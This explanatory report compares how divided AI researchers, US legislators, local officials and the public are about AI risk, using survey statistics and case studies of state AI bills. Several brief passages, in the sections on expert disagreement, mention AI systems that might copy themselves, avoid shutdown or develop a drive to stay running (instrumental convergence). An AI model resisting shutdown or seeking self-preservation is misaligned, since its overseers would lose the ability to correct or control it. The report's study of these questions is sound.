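# Do elites disagree about AI risk more than the public does, and why does it matter?

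## What would it mean for elites to disagree more than the public?

AI risk is possible harm from artificial intelligence, ranging from job losses and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI systems or human extinction. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, pollsters have repeatedly asked the public about these harms. They have asked AI researchers, politicians and the people who run AI companies less often, and most of the surveys that allow a comparison come from the United States.

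The American public looks fairly united. In a September 2026 AP-NORC Center poll, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, said AI was developing too quickly, while 8% said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) lists this figure alongside five other national surveys with broadly similar results.

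Prominent people, meanwhile, disagree about AI risk, including the three researchers whom the press calls the "godfathers" of AI. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was not unreasonable, according to 董 in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?"). Yoshua Bengio thinks "we're racing towards huge dangers", as quoted in a CBS News (2026) headline. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is not at all worried about extinction and calls Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, "deluded". Political and business leaders also disagree. Leaders of the big AI companies have asked for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, but President Trump has resisted one for fear of giving China an advantage, according to Ortutay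 and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

Elites may disagree about AI risk more than the public does, but comparing polls of the public with quarrels between experts can't establish this. Pollsters try to reach everyone in proportion, while journalists call the people with the sharpest views. The dispute between LeCun and Bengio shows that two eminent researchers are far apart, but not how many of their colleagues are close to either of them. In *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, the sociologists DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996) describe a retired senator who made the same inference in the other direction, taking growing partisanship in Congress in 1995 as a reflection of a divided country. They called this reasoning natural but "potentially misleading", and insisted that polarization means the extent of disagreement,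 however politely or rudely people express it.

A single headline percentage from an elite survey does not show how much elites disagree either. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. That result could reflect a broad worried majority or a nearly even split.

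### Who counts as an elite

In this report, an elite is someone whose position gives them unusual influence over AI policy or debate: an AI expert, an officeholder or a leader of an AI company. Political scientists define the term in different ways. *How Responsive are Political Elites?*, a review of experiments on how public officials treat citizens, includes every government official at any level, elected or not, from members of Congress to municipal bureaucrats. A survey of American political elites by Furnas and LaPira uses a broader definition that adds lobbyists, judges, pundits, scientists and business leaders, according to a summary in Society Today's *Egocentrism in politics*.

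Such a broad definition of "elite" causes problems for AI because it combines groups with different incentives. Officeholders run under a party label and need votes. Company leaders sell the product, and any rule would fall on them first. Experts don't need votes, and not all of them depend on sales. The categories also overlap, since some company heads are scientists and many scientists work for the companies. Pooling these groups can make elites look divided even when the members of each group agree with one another. If 100 experts all want the government to license powerful AI models and 100 company leaders all oppose it, the combined elite splits 50 to 50, the largest division possible on a yes-or-no question. With 300 experts instead of 100, the split would be 75 to 25, and the elite would look much more united.

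People's positions in the debate do not neatly match their job titles either. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two sides.

### Three things that go by the name of disagreement

Spread is how far apart answers are within one group. The party gap is the percentage-point difference between Democrats and Republicans within one group. The elite–public gap is the difference between the typical elite answer and the typical public answer. Only spread and the party gap are relevant to whether elites are more divided than the public.

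The gap between the average elite answer and the average public answer doesn't show which group disagrees more internally. Suppose a survey uses a five-point scale from −2 ("strongly oppose") to +2 ("strongly favour"). If every expert answers −1 and every member of the public answers +2, the gap is a large three points, but everyone agrees with the rest of their own group. If instead half the experts answer −2, half answer +2, and the whole public answers 0, both averages are 0 even though the experts are as divided as the scale allows.

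A raw gap between elite and public opinion may also reflect demographics. Elites tend to differ from the public in age, schooling and sex, and opinions can vary with these traits. Guntermann and Lenz, in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, summarise a 2022 analysis in which Kertzer compared elites and ordinary citizens who had taken part in parallel experiments. The effect of the experimental treatment differed significantly between the groups in only 19 of 162 comparisons, and the two held similar foreign policy attitudes once Kertzer allowed for demographic characteristics. This finding may not apply to AI, where experts have technical knowledge that most people lack, but it is a reason to check the demographics of the elites in a survey before attributing their opinions to their position.

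### A measure of spread

The usual way to put a number on spread is the standard deviation. Find the group's average answer, take each person's distance from it, square the distances, average the squares and take the square root:

s = √( Σ(x − m)² / N )

where x is a person's answer, m the group's average and N the number of people. On the scale from −2 to +2 the result is 0 if everyone gives the same answer. If half the group sits at each end, the average is 0, everyone is 2 away from it, and s is 2, the highest value possible. A group with a fifth of its members at each of the five points comes out at about 1.4.

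The maximum fits what most people mean by a divided group. *Public Ideological Polarization* (2025) likewise treats polarization on an issue as greatest when views gather at opposing extremes with little in between. Terms vary more. In *Disambiguation of social polarization concepts and measures*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2016) distinguish nine senses of polarization. They use "spread" for the distance between the two most extreme answers and classify the standard deviation as a measure of "dispersion". Spread in their sense is of little use for a large opinion survey, because one person at each end is enough to push it to the maximum.

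The standard deviation does not capture the shape of a distribution. A group with half its members at −1 and half at +1 has a standard deviation of 1, and so does a group with three quarters at 0 and an eighth at each extreme, −2 and +2. The first group is two moderate camps with nobody in the middle, while the second is a large centre with two small fringes. A politician looking for a compromise would much prefer the second. DiMaggio and colleagues therefore use a separate statistic, kurtosis, to track the two-camp pattern.

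Percentages also obscure how strongly people feel, because they count everyone in a category the same. The 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival combines 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were only somewhat concerned.

### The same majority, with and without a party gap

Consider two groups, each made up of two parties of equal size, and a proposed rule on AI. In group A both parties favour the rule by 70 to 30. In group B one party favours it by 90 to 10 and the other splits 50 to 50.

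| | First party in favour | Second party in favour | Overall support | Party gap | Spread (favour = +1, oppose = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.92 |
| Group B | 90% | 50% | 70% | 40 points | 0.92 |

The two groups differ only in their party gap. A newspaper would report both as "70% in favour", and their spread is the same because the formula for spread doesn't use party membership.

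Even in group B, party accounts for only about a fifth of the disagreement, despite the 40-point gap. The parties' average scores are 0.8 and 0, each 0.4 away from the overall average of 0.4. The square of that distance is 0.16, out of a total of 0.84 (the square of 0.92). The rest is disagreement between members of the same party, most of it inside the party that split down the middle. DiMaggio and colleagues think these internal divisions matter for politics because two groups are likely to clash when they are far apart and each is united, since nobody can claim to speak for a divided group.

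Spread and party gap can also change differently over time. *Partisans without constraint* (Baldassarri and Gelman, 2007) starts from the finding that Americans' answers on individual issues had not become more varied over two or three decades, while the electorate had become more partisan.

Real AI polls with similar overall results have party gaps of different sizes. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points. According to Roser, a June 2026 Pew Research Center poll found that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans felt more concerned than excited about AI, a gap of 7 points. Party gaps deserve separate attention because many people form opinions from elite cues, the signals of where a trusted leader or party stands.

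### Beliefs, policies and particular rules

Beliefs about AI risk (what will happen) differ from policy preferences (what the government should do), and people who agree on one may disagree on the other. Someone can think AI will probably destroy many jobs and still oppose regulating it, perhaps because they distrust the government or fear that China will pull ahead. Someone else can find talk of extinction absurd and still want strict rules on AI in hiring.

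Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected US county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about most of the expected harms and benefits of AI, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of policies to address them. Questions about harms alone would have shown fairly little disagreement between the parties.

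Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act. Pew's "more concerned than excited" question is largely about feelings, so answers to it are weak evidence of support for a law.

Support for regulation in general is also a poor guide to support for a specific rule. In 2023, 74% of the local officials agreed that the government should regulate AI. Across the two waves, 80% thought stricter data privacy rules would be beneficial, and 72% thought the same of rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Only 52% thought audits of AI hiring tools would be beneficial, and only 24% thought so of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Respondents asked about "regulation" can each have in mind the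 rule they like best. The general question also asked whether they agreed with a statement, which makes the answers prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree whatever the statement is.

Much of the public's agreement is about general goals. About eight in ten US adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government. People who share that goal may still disagree about whether to license AI models, who should inspect them and what to do if a company refuses.

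### Who answers the surveys

Any comparison of two groups depends on whom the researchers reached. In a probability sample, chance decides whom they invite, and every member of the population has a known chance of selection. AP-NORC drew its 2,140 respondents from a panel built this way and gives a margin of sampling error of 2.9 percentage points. (A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 2.1; weighting and the design of the panel cost some precision.)

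Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels, which anyone can join. Roser excludes them, pointing to an opt-in poll in which one in five US adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. Pew put the same question to its own probability-based panel and got 3%. Careless or insincere respondents are a particular problem in a study of division because some pick extreme answers, making the public look more divided than it is.

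Elites are harder to survey than the public because there are few of them (Congress has 535 voting members), they are busy, and their staff turn away survey requests. Furnas and LaPira obtained 3,743 responses at a response rate of 5.0%, which implies that they approached roughly 75,000 people. A low response rate doesn't bias the results if those who reply resemble those who don't, but that is an optimistic assumption on AI. If people with strong views at either end are more likely to respond, the survey will overstate the spread of opinion. If mainly worried people respond, the average will shift and the survey may understate the spread.

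Small samples make party gaps especially uncertain, because each party supplies only part of the sample. Hatz and colleagues had 504 respondents in 2023. In a random sample of about that size, split equally between two parties, with opinion in each near 50 to 50, the margin of error on the party gap would be almost 9 points either way, so a measured gap of 8 points could easily be due to chance. Surveys of AI experts have an added difficulty because no official register of experts exists, so researchers have to decide for themselves who qualifies.

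## How much do AI experts disagree with one another?

There is no register of AI experts, so survey researchers usually settle for people who have published papers about AI. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 authors chosen at random from an online repository of research papers. They analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024, and think theirs is the largest survey of AI researchers to date. The response rate was 7.6%. Respondents worked in 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States, and 77% had jobs in universities or research organisations.

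Most earlier surveys asked researchers for predictions. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. No worry dominated. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe.

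O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3.4% as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in the media and in policy, but it is easy to read too much into that figure. They counted worries about "alignment and control" (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Together with existential risk, these total 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, although the sum may count some answers twice because they fell into more than one category. Researchers can also name another worry first without dismissing extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about the fake videos already in circulation.

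The team had expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's, and they did on benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public in a 2023 survey. The two groups' views on harms were closer than expected, and both ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime highest. Because the comparison is between a worldwide sample of specialists and the public of one country a year earlier, it is good evidence that the two groups rank harms similarly, but of little else.

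### How a low median hides a wide spread

The best-known numbers on expert opinion about extinction are now three years old. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. AI Impacts asked each of three random groups a different question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

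| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26.0 points |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |

A median of 5% sounds like a profession that sees a small risk and more or less agrees about it. The rest of the first row looks quite different. The middle half of the answers covered a range of 19 percentage points. Since the bottom of that range has to lie somewhere between 0% and the median of 5%, the top must lie between 19% and 24%. So a quarter of the researchers gave an answer of at least 19%, nearly four times the median, and these high answers pull the mean up to three times the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial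 intelligence at 10%*, went back to the same 1,321 answers and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. (Kauk's main interest was in what AI models say when they get the same question. Their answers varied about a fifth as much as the researchers' did.)

Researchers were also divided fairly evenly on whether the risk is at least 10%. Between 41% and 51% put it that high on the three extinction questions, and 38% did on a more general question about how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be.

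Some of this disagreement may be noise caused by the wording of the questions. In the second row of the table, the group asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median twice as high as the group asked about extinction from AI by any route. The first can't be more probable than the second, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Wording also affected answers about dates. Researchers asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing gave answers averaging 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years implied 34. O'Donovan and colleagues object to the whole approach, arguing that it treats respondents as having privileged access to the future and reveals little about how unsure they are.

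These are good reasons not to treat 5% as a measurement of the risk, but weaker reasons to doubt that researchers disagree. Even if both numbers are rough, someone who writes 0% and someone who writes 70% probably hold different opinions. But the standard deviation of 23 points probably overstates how much researchers' settled opinions differ, because some of it comes from people making up a figure on the spot.

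### Uncertainty and disagreement

Newer forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its experts include heavily cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey in the first three rounds. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics.

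In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the typical expert would give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the later 2050s.

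The experts' forecast also has a range, from a 25% chance by 2039 to a 75% chance by 2065. This range describes how unsure the typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree with one another. If every expert on the panel had given the same dates, the range would be just as wide even though they all agreed.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* distinguishes each expert's uncertainty from disagreement between experts. The median expert in its data was uncertain, giving a 20% chance that AI could do all human tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Experts also disagreed with one another, with a quarter putting the probability for 2048 below 1% and another quarter putting it above 60%. Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about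 when AI would surpass humans at every task, only 10% said "a lot".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the panel's newest risk questions, from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. These medians, like the 5% from 2023, don't show how far apart the experts were, but the experts' written reasons show one thing they disagreed about. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before anything killed a tenth of the population, while others were less confident of that.

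The choice of panel and question can matter as much as differences within a panel. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it came, would come by 2031. Together, these imply a chance of about 16% by 2031. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of 272 international experts who considered 24 kinds of AI risk separately. For 18 of the 24, their average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10%, if organisations took no new measures. MIT's definition of catastrophe had a similar threshold for financial losses but a much higher one for deaths, at more than a million. It also included intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms, which accounts for some of the difference. Averages also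 run higher than medians when a few people give very high answers. Even so, the two studies give very different impressions of what experts think about the next five years.

### Why they differ

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether forecasters would agree more after hearing one another's arguments, by paying 169 of them to persuade one another over several months. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Karger and colleagues (2023) report in *Forecasting existential risks* that the participants barely converged, and that they disagreed about AI more than about any other risk.

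The Forecasting Research Institute followed this with a smaller, more intensive exercise in April and May 2023, an "adversarial collaboration" in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 11 "concerned" participants, all of them experts in the subject, and 11 "sceptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts. Because the institute picked people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general, but the exercise can help explain why they are divided.

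Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

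Expectations about the near future explained little of the disagreement. The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that will be answered by 2030 and whose answers ought to change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the institute calculated that one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

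The two groups also agreed that very capable AI is likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they gave very different dates for when AI would then replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Their forecasts of severe outcomes over the next thousand years were fairly similar. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a group of outcomes that included extinction, a large fall in population and very low human well-being.

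The disagreement is mostly about facts that nobody can check yet, so people rely on different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that many species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of predicting the future. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this preference for long arguments is a result of worrying about AI rather than a cause. The reader argued that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record is evidence against them.

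Differences in values can't directly explain why one person says 20% and another 0.12%, because both are predicting what will happen, not how bad it would be. Values might still affect the forecasts indirectly, through wishful thinking or loyalty to a group. For both sides, one of the more informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds, which would be surprising if everyone were judging the arguments alone.

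*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) proposes that many sceptics don't know the arguments for AI risk. Field surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers, and found that their beliefs tended to fall into two groups. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always switch off a misbehaving system. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation. The "tool" view was more common among people unfamiliar with AI safety research. Across the whole survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to stay running and gain control.

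The evidence that ignorance is the cause is weak. The correlation between knowing that term and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. When Field had respondents read short texts about AI risk, their opinions hardly changed. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration knew the arguments very well after 80 hours and remained sceptical.

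Field's results don't establish that experts form two camps, because beliefs would correlate in the same way if concern about AI varied smoothly across the profession. The survey had nine statements, each answered on a five-point scale, and the standard deviations ranged from 1.03 to 1.32, well below the maximum of 2. Opinion was therefore widely scattered but not split between the extremes.

### From extinction to regulation

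AI experts agree more about some of the responses to extinction risk than about how large the risk is. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Acquiescence bias may have inflated the overlap, but the two views are compatible, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve work. Of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, a much larger share than put the risk of extinction at 10% or more.

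The speed of AI development divides them far more. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what pace over the following five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. Scored from −2 for "much slower" to +2 for "much faster", the answers have a standard deviation of 1.15. Opinion may have shifted since then. In the 2026 survey that Sandle reported, a majority favored slowing or stopping, though that result concerned only the most advanced systems.

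Preferences about speed seem to follow beliefs about danger. One of the strongest correlations in Field's data was between how serious people considered the risk and how late they wanted AGI built. The link is weaker in the larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. In that survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

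Researchers looked less divided on rules for today's AI. Two thirds told O'Donovan and colleagues that the creators of AI systems should be held responsible for their effects. Only a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images, and more than 65% wanted some restriction, such as permission from the creator or a right to opt out. Industry researchers were nearly as likely as academics to insist on explicit permission (43% against 47%). A Pew Research Center survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, also found that AI experts wanted more regulation. None of these studies compares support for a particular law among researchers with high and low estimates of extinction risk, so there is only indirect evidence that disagreement about extinction is separate from disagreement about rules. That evidence is stronger for copyright and liability than for a cap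 on the most powerful models, where views on extinction ought to matter most.

The heads of AI companies are too few for a survey to be much use. By autumn 2026, leaders of the big companies had requested a slowdown, which shows some agreement about pace but commits nobody to a particular limit on AI's capabilities. A limit requires a way to measure capability, a level that no model may pass and someone to enforce it. Companies have reason to argue over each of these, because any measure would restrict some of them sooner than others. Industry researchers may not fully support the leaders, either. In Field's survey, industry respondents were the group most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, though there were only about 18 of them. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI. Both surveys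 predate the leaders' request.

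## How much do legislators and local officials disagree?

Nearly all American officeholders identify with a party, so surveys of them can measure the gap between the parties as well as the spread of opinion. Two surveys do this in useful detail. One polled state legislators about a year before ChatGPT's release, and the other polled local officials twice, about six months before the release and six months after it.

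### State legislators before ChatGPT

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (*How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026) emailed a questionnaire to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. They heard back from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Staff could answer on a legislator's behalf. Nobody replied from California or Texas, and Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

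The percentages imply about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. Even in random samples of that size, the margin of error on a party gap can reach 18 points either way, and these samples weren't random. A legislator who answered a questionnaire about AI in 2021 was probably more interested in the subject than most. So the survey can detect a big difference between the parties, but it can't distinguish a gap of 5 points from no gap.

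Democrats and Republicans were close on whether AI posed a problem. Overall, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait until people knew more about it, with no significant difference between the parties. And 73% called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, while the rest thought they would not be too difficult to address. Both questions had respondents choose which of two positions was closer to their own, so acquiescence bias can't explain the answers. That bias may well have increased agreement with the statement that AI "should be carefully managed", which reached 96%, though few people would reject that statement anyway.

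The parties were much further apart on some uses of AI and on what the government should do.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
| Would support a data privacy law | 70% | 61% | 9 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits in online recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | 3 points (Republicans higher) |
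| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labour | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% | 33 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 points |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% | 29 points |

Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support legislation to build the government's own capacity and expertise in AI. The big gaps all involve issues the parties were fighting over long before AI came along, namely the police, the military and the size of government. The policing question mentioned the complaint that predictive software increases arrests in minority neighbourhoods, which would remind most American legislators where their party stood. The parties had no such history of disagreement over self-driving cars, and they gave nearly the same answers about them.

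Legislators chose between formal government regulation of AI, government monitoring and incentives for companies without formal rules, and self-regulation by companies. No Democrats and only 8% of Republicans chose self-regulation. Among Republicans, 53% chose monitoring and incentives, and 38% chose formal regulation.

Party accounts for only about 8% of the variation in whether these legislators wanted formal regulation, despite the 29-point gap between the parties. Jacobson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many answers. Among the 91 respondents who answered all 12 relevant questions, the main dimension ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern about ethics and regulation. It explained 54% of the variation and had little relation to party. Party was more closely related to a second dimension,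 which explained 21%.

Respondents also meant different things by "regulating". While 65% wanted to start regulating AI now, only about 48% chose formal regulation, so at least one legislator in six seems to have wanted to start with informal regulation.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 local officials in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Between the two waves, the share of Democrats who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 75% to 84%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, which cut the party gap from 32 points to 16.

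Sampling error probably doesn't explain all of that change. If the samples were random and each was split evenly between the parties, the margin of error on the change would be about 11 points, so the gap may have narrowed by as little as 5 points or as much as 27.

However, Republican agreement had more room to grow. The share who did not agree fell from 25% to 16% among Democrats, a drop of just over a third, and from 57% to 32% among Republicans, a drop of just over two fifths. If the Republican share had fallen only at the Democratic rate, the gap between the parties would still have closed to about 20 points, so most of the narrowing reflects where the parties started. The change among Republicans is more striking, since they went from a nearly even split to agreeing by more than two to one.

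ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the rise, but the surveys can't separate its effect from that of other events that year, including many public warnings from AI researchers. The question asked respondents whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement, so acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree regardless of content, may have inflated the percentages in both waves, though it would not by itself make them rise.

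The parties differed less about the effects they expected from AI, which included more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation as well as gains in innovation and infrastructure. Many officials felt underprepared to deal with AI, which is a reason to be careful with the 2023 figures. An official who has barely thought about how to regulate AI can agree that the government should do it and later object to a specific bill.

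### What happened to five bills

Jacobson and colleagues also followed AI bills through three state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, reviewing the testimony, the debates and every vote. Their four case studies cover five bills, because Illinois passed one law on AI in hiring and then amended it.

A 2019 Idaho bill covered software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The first version required proof that such tools were free from bias. One legislator denied that they were biased, and a spokesman for the state's criminal defence lawyers argued that the existing bail system was a much bigger source of unfairness than "a theoretical potential problem" with algorithms. The bill narrowly passed in committee. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then dropped the bias requirement but kept a rule opening all documents about the tools to public inspection, with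 no exception for trade secrets. The Republican-dominated legislature passed this version unanimously.

Two sets of witnesses made this easier. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. This interested some legislators who had opposed the bill, because it turned a question about criminal justice into one about how the state uses software. The other important witness was the head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, who also played a central part in drafting the bill. These companies wanted limits on the software because they lose business when courts release people without bail, so Republicans could support regulation and an established industry at the same time.

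Illinois began with a mild law in 2019 that made employers tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews and get their consent. Businesses did not mind, and both parties voted for it. A 2021 amendment made employers report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and hires to the state if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as a minimal burden. Other Republicans thought any reporting was too much for small businesses, and a small bloc in each chamber voted against the amendment.

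Colorado's insurance bill, also from 2021, was the only one of the five to pass on a party-line vote. It addressed discrimination by algorithms that help set insurance prices, requiring insurers to test their own systems and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. Much of the argument was about how much racial bias existed in insurance and whether the market or the government should correct it.

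A year later Colorado passed a bill that paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools, set interim rules and created a group to work out permanent ones. Republicans split, and some of the loudest opponents of the insurance bill voted for this one. Six academics gave evidence, all in favour, and a representative of the state's police chiefs supported pausing further purchases until there were rules. The only two witnesses against the bill came from a security industry association and Clearview AI, a company that sells facial recognition.

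The two Colorado bills are evidence against the idea that strict tools divide the parties. The insurance bill had no enforcement mechanism and still split the legislature along party lines, while the stronger facial recognition bill attracted Republican votes. The bills also differed in other ways. Racial discrimination was the central concern of the insurance bill but only one of several behind the facial recognition bill. The insurance bill regulated private companies, and insurers largely opposed it as a bloc. The facial recognition bill regulated public bodies, and users of the technology disagreed among themselves.

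Jacobson and colleagues attribute the votes partly to the academics, whom both parties in their survey were willing to consult on ethical questions. On average, each party ranked academics second of seven groups worth listening to on that subject, though Republicans ranked private companies far higher than Democrats did. The academics may have persuaded some Republicans. But the five bills differ in half a dozen ways, so nobody can tell which difference produced the votes, and a topic that divides the parties less may also attract different witnesses.

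They call the sponsors' approach "subsystem shopping", which means choosing the established policy area where a new issue will get the friendliest reception. Facial recognition was an easier subject when it included schools as well as police forces than when it was about policing alone. The approach works while an issue is new and no party has claimed it.

All five bills became law, so they provide limited evidence about disagreement. A bill that split the parties could pass in Colorado because Democrats controlled the legislature. In a state with divided control, the same bill would probably have failed, and the study would have left it out. The sample therefore omits many cases where party conflict would have been most damaging.

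### Is the agreement real?

This leads Jacobson and colleagues to worry that early agreement on AI was partly a "pseudo-consensus". Both parties voted for rules on notice, consent and transparency, but perhaps for incompatible reasons. A Democrat might support a weak law because nothing stronger could pass, or as a first step towards a stronger law. A Republican might vote for the same law because it costs business little, signals that the state accepts the technology, and removes the pressure for stricter rules. Representative Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, made a version of this complaint, arguing that telling applicants about AI would not stop discrimination and might help employers justify using AI.

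These motives are mostly inference, since legislators don't usually say that they are supporting a bill to prevent a better one. But if the argument is right, the parties should disagree more as legislatures take up more demanding bills.

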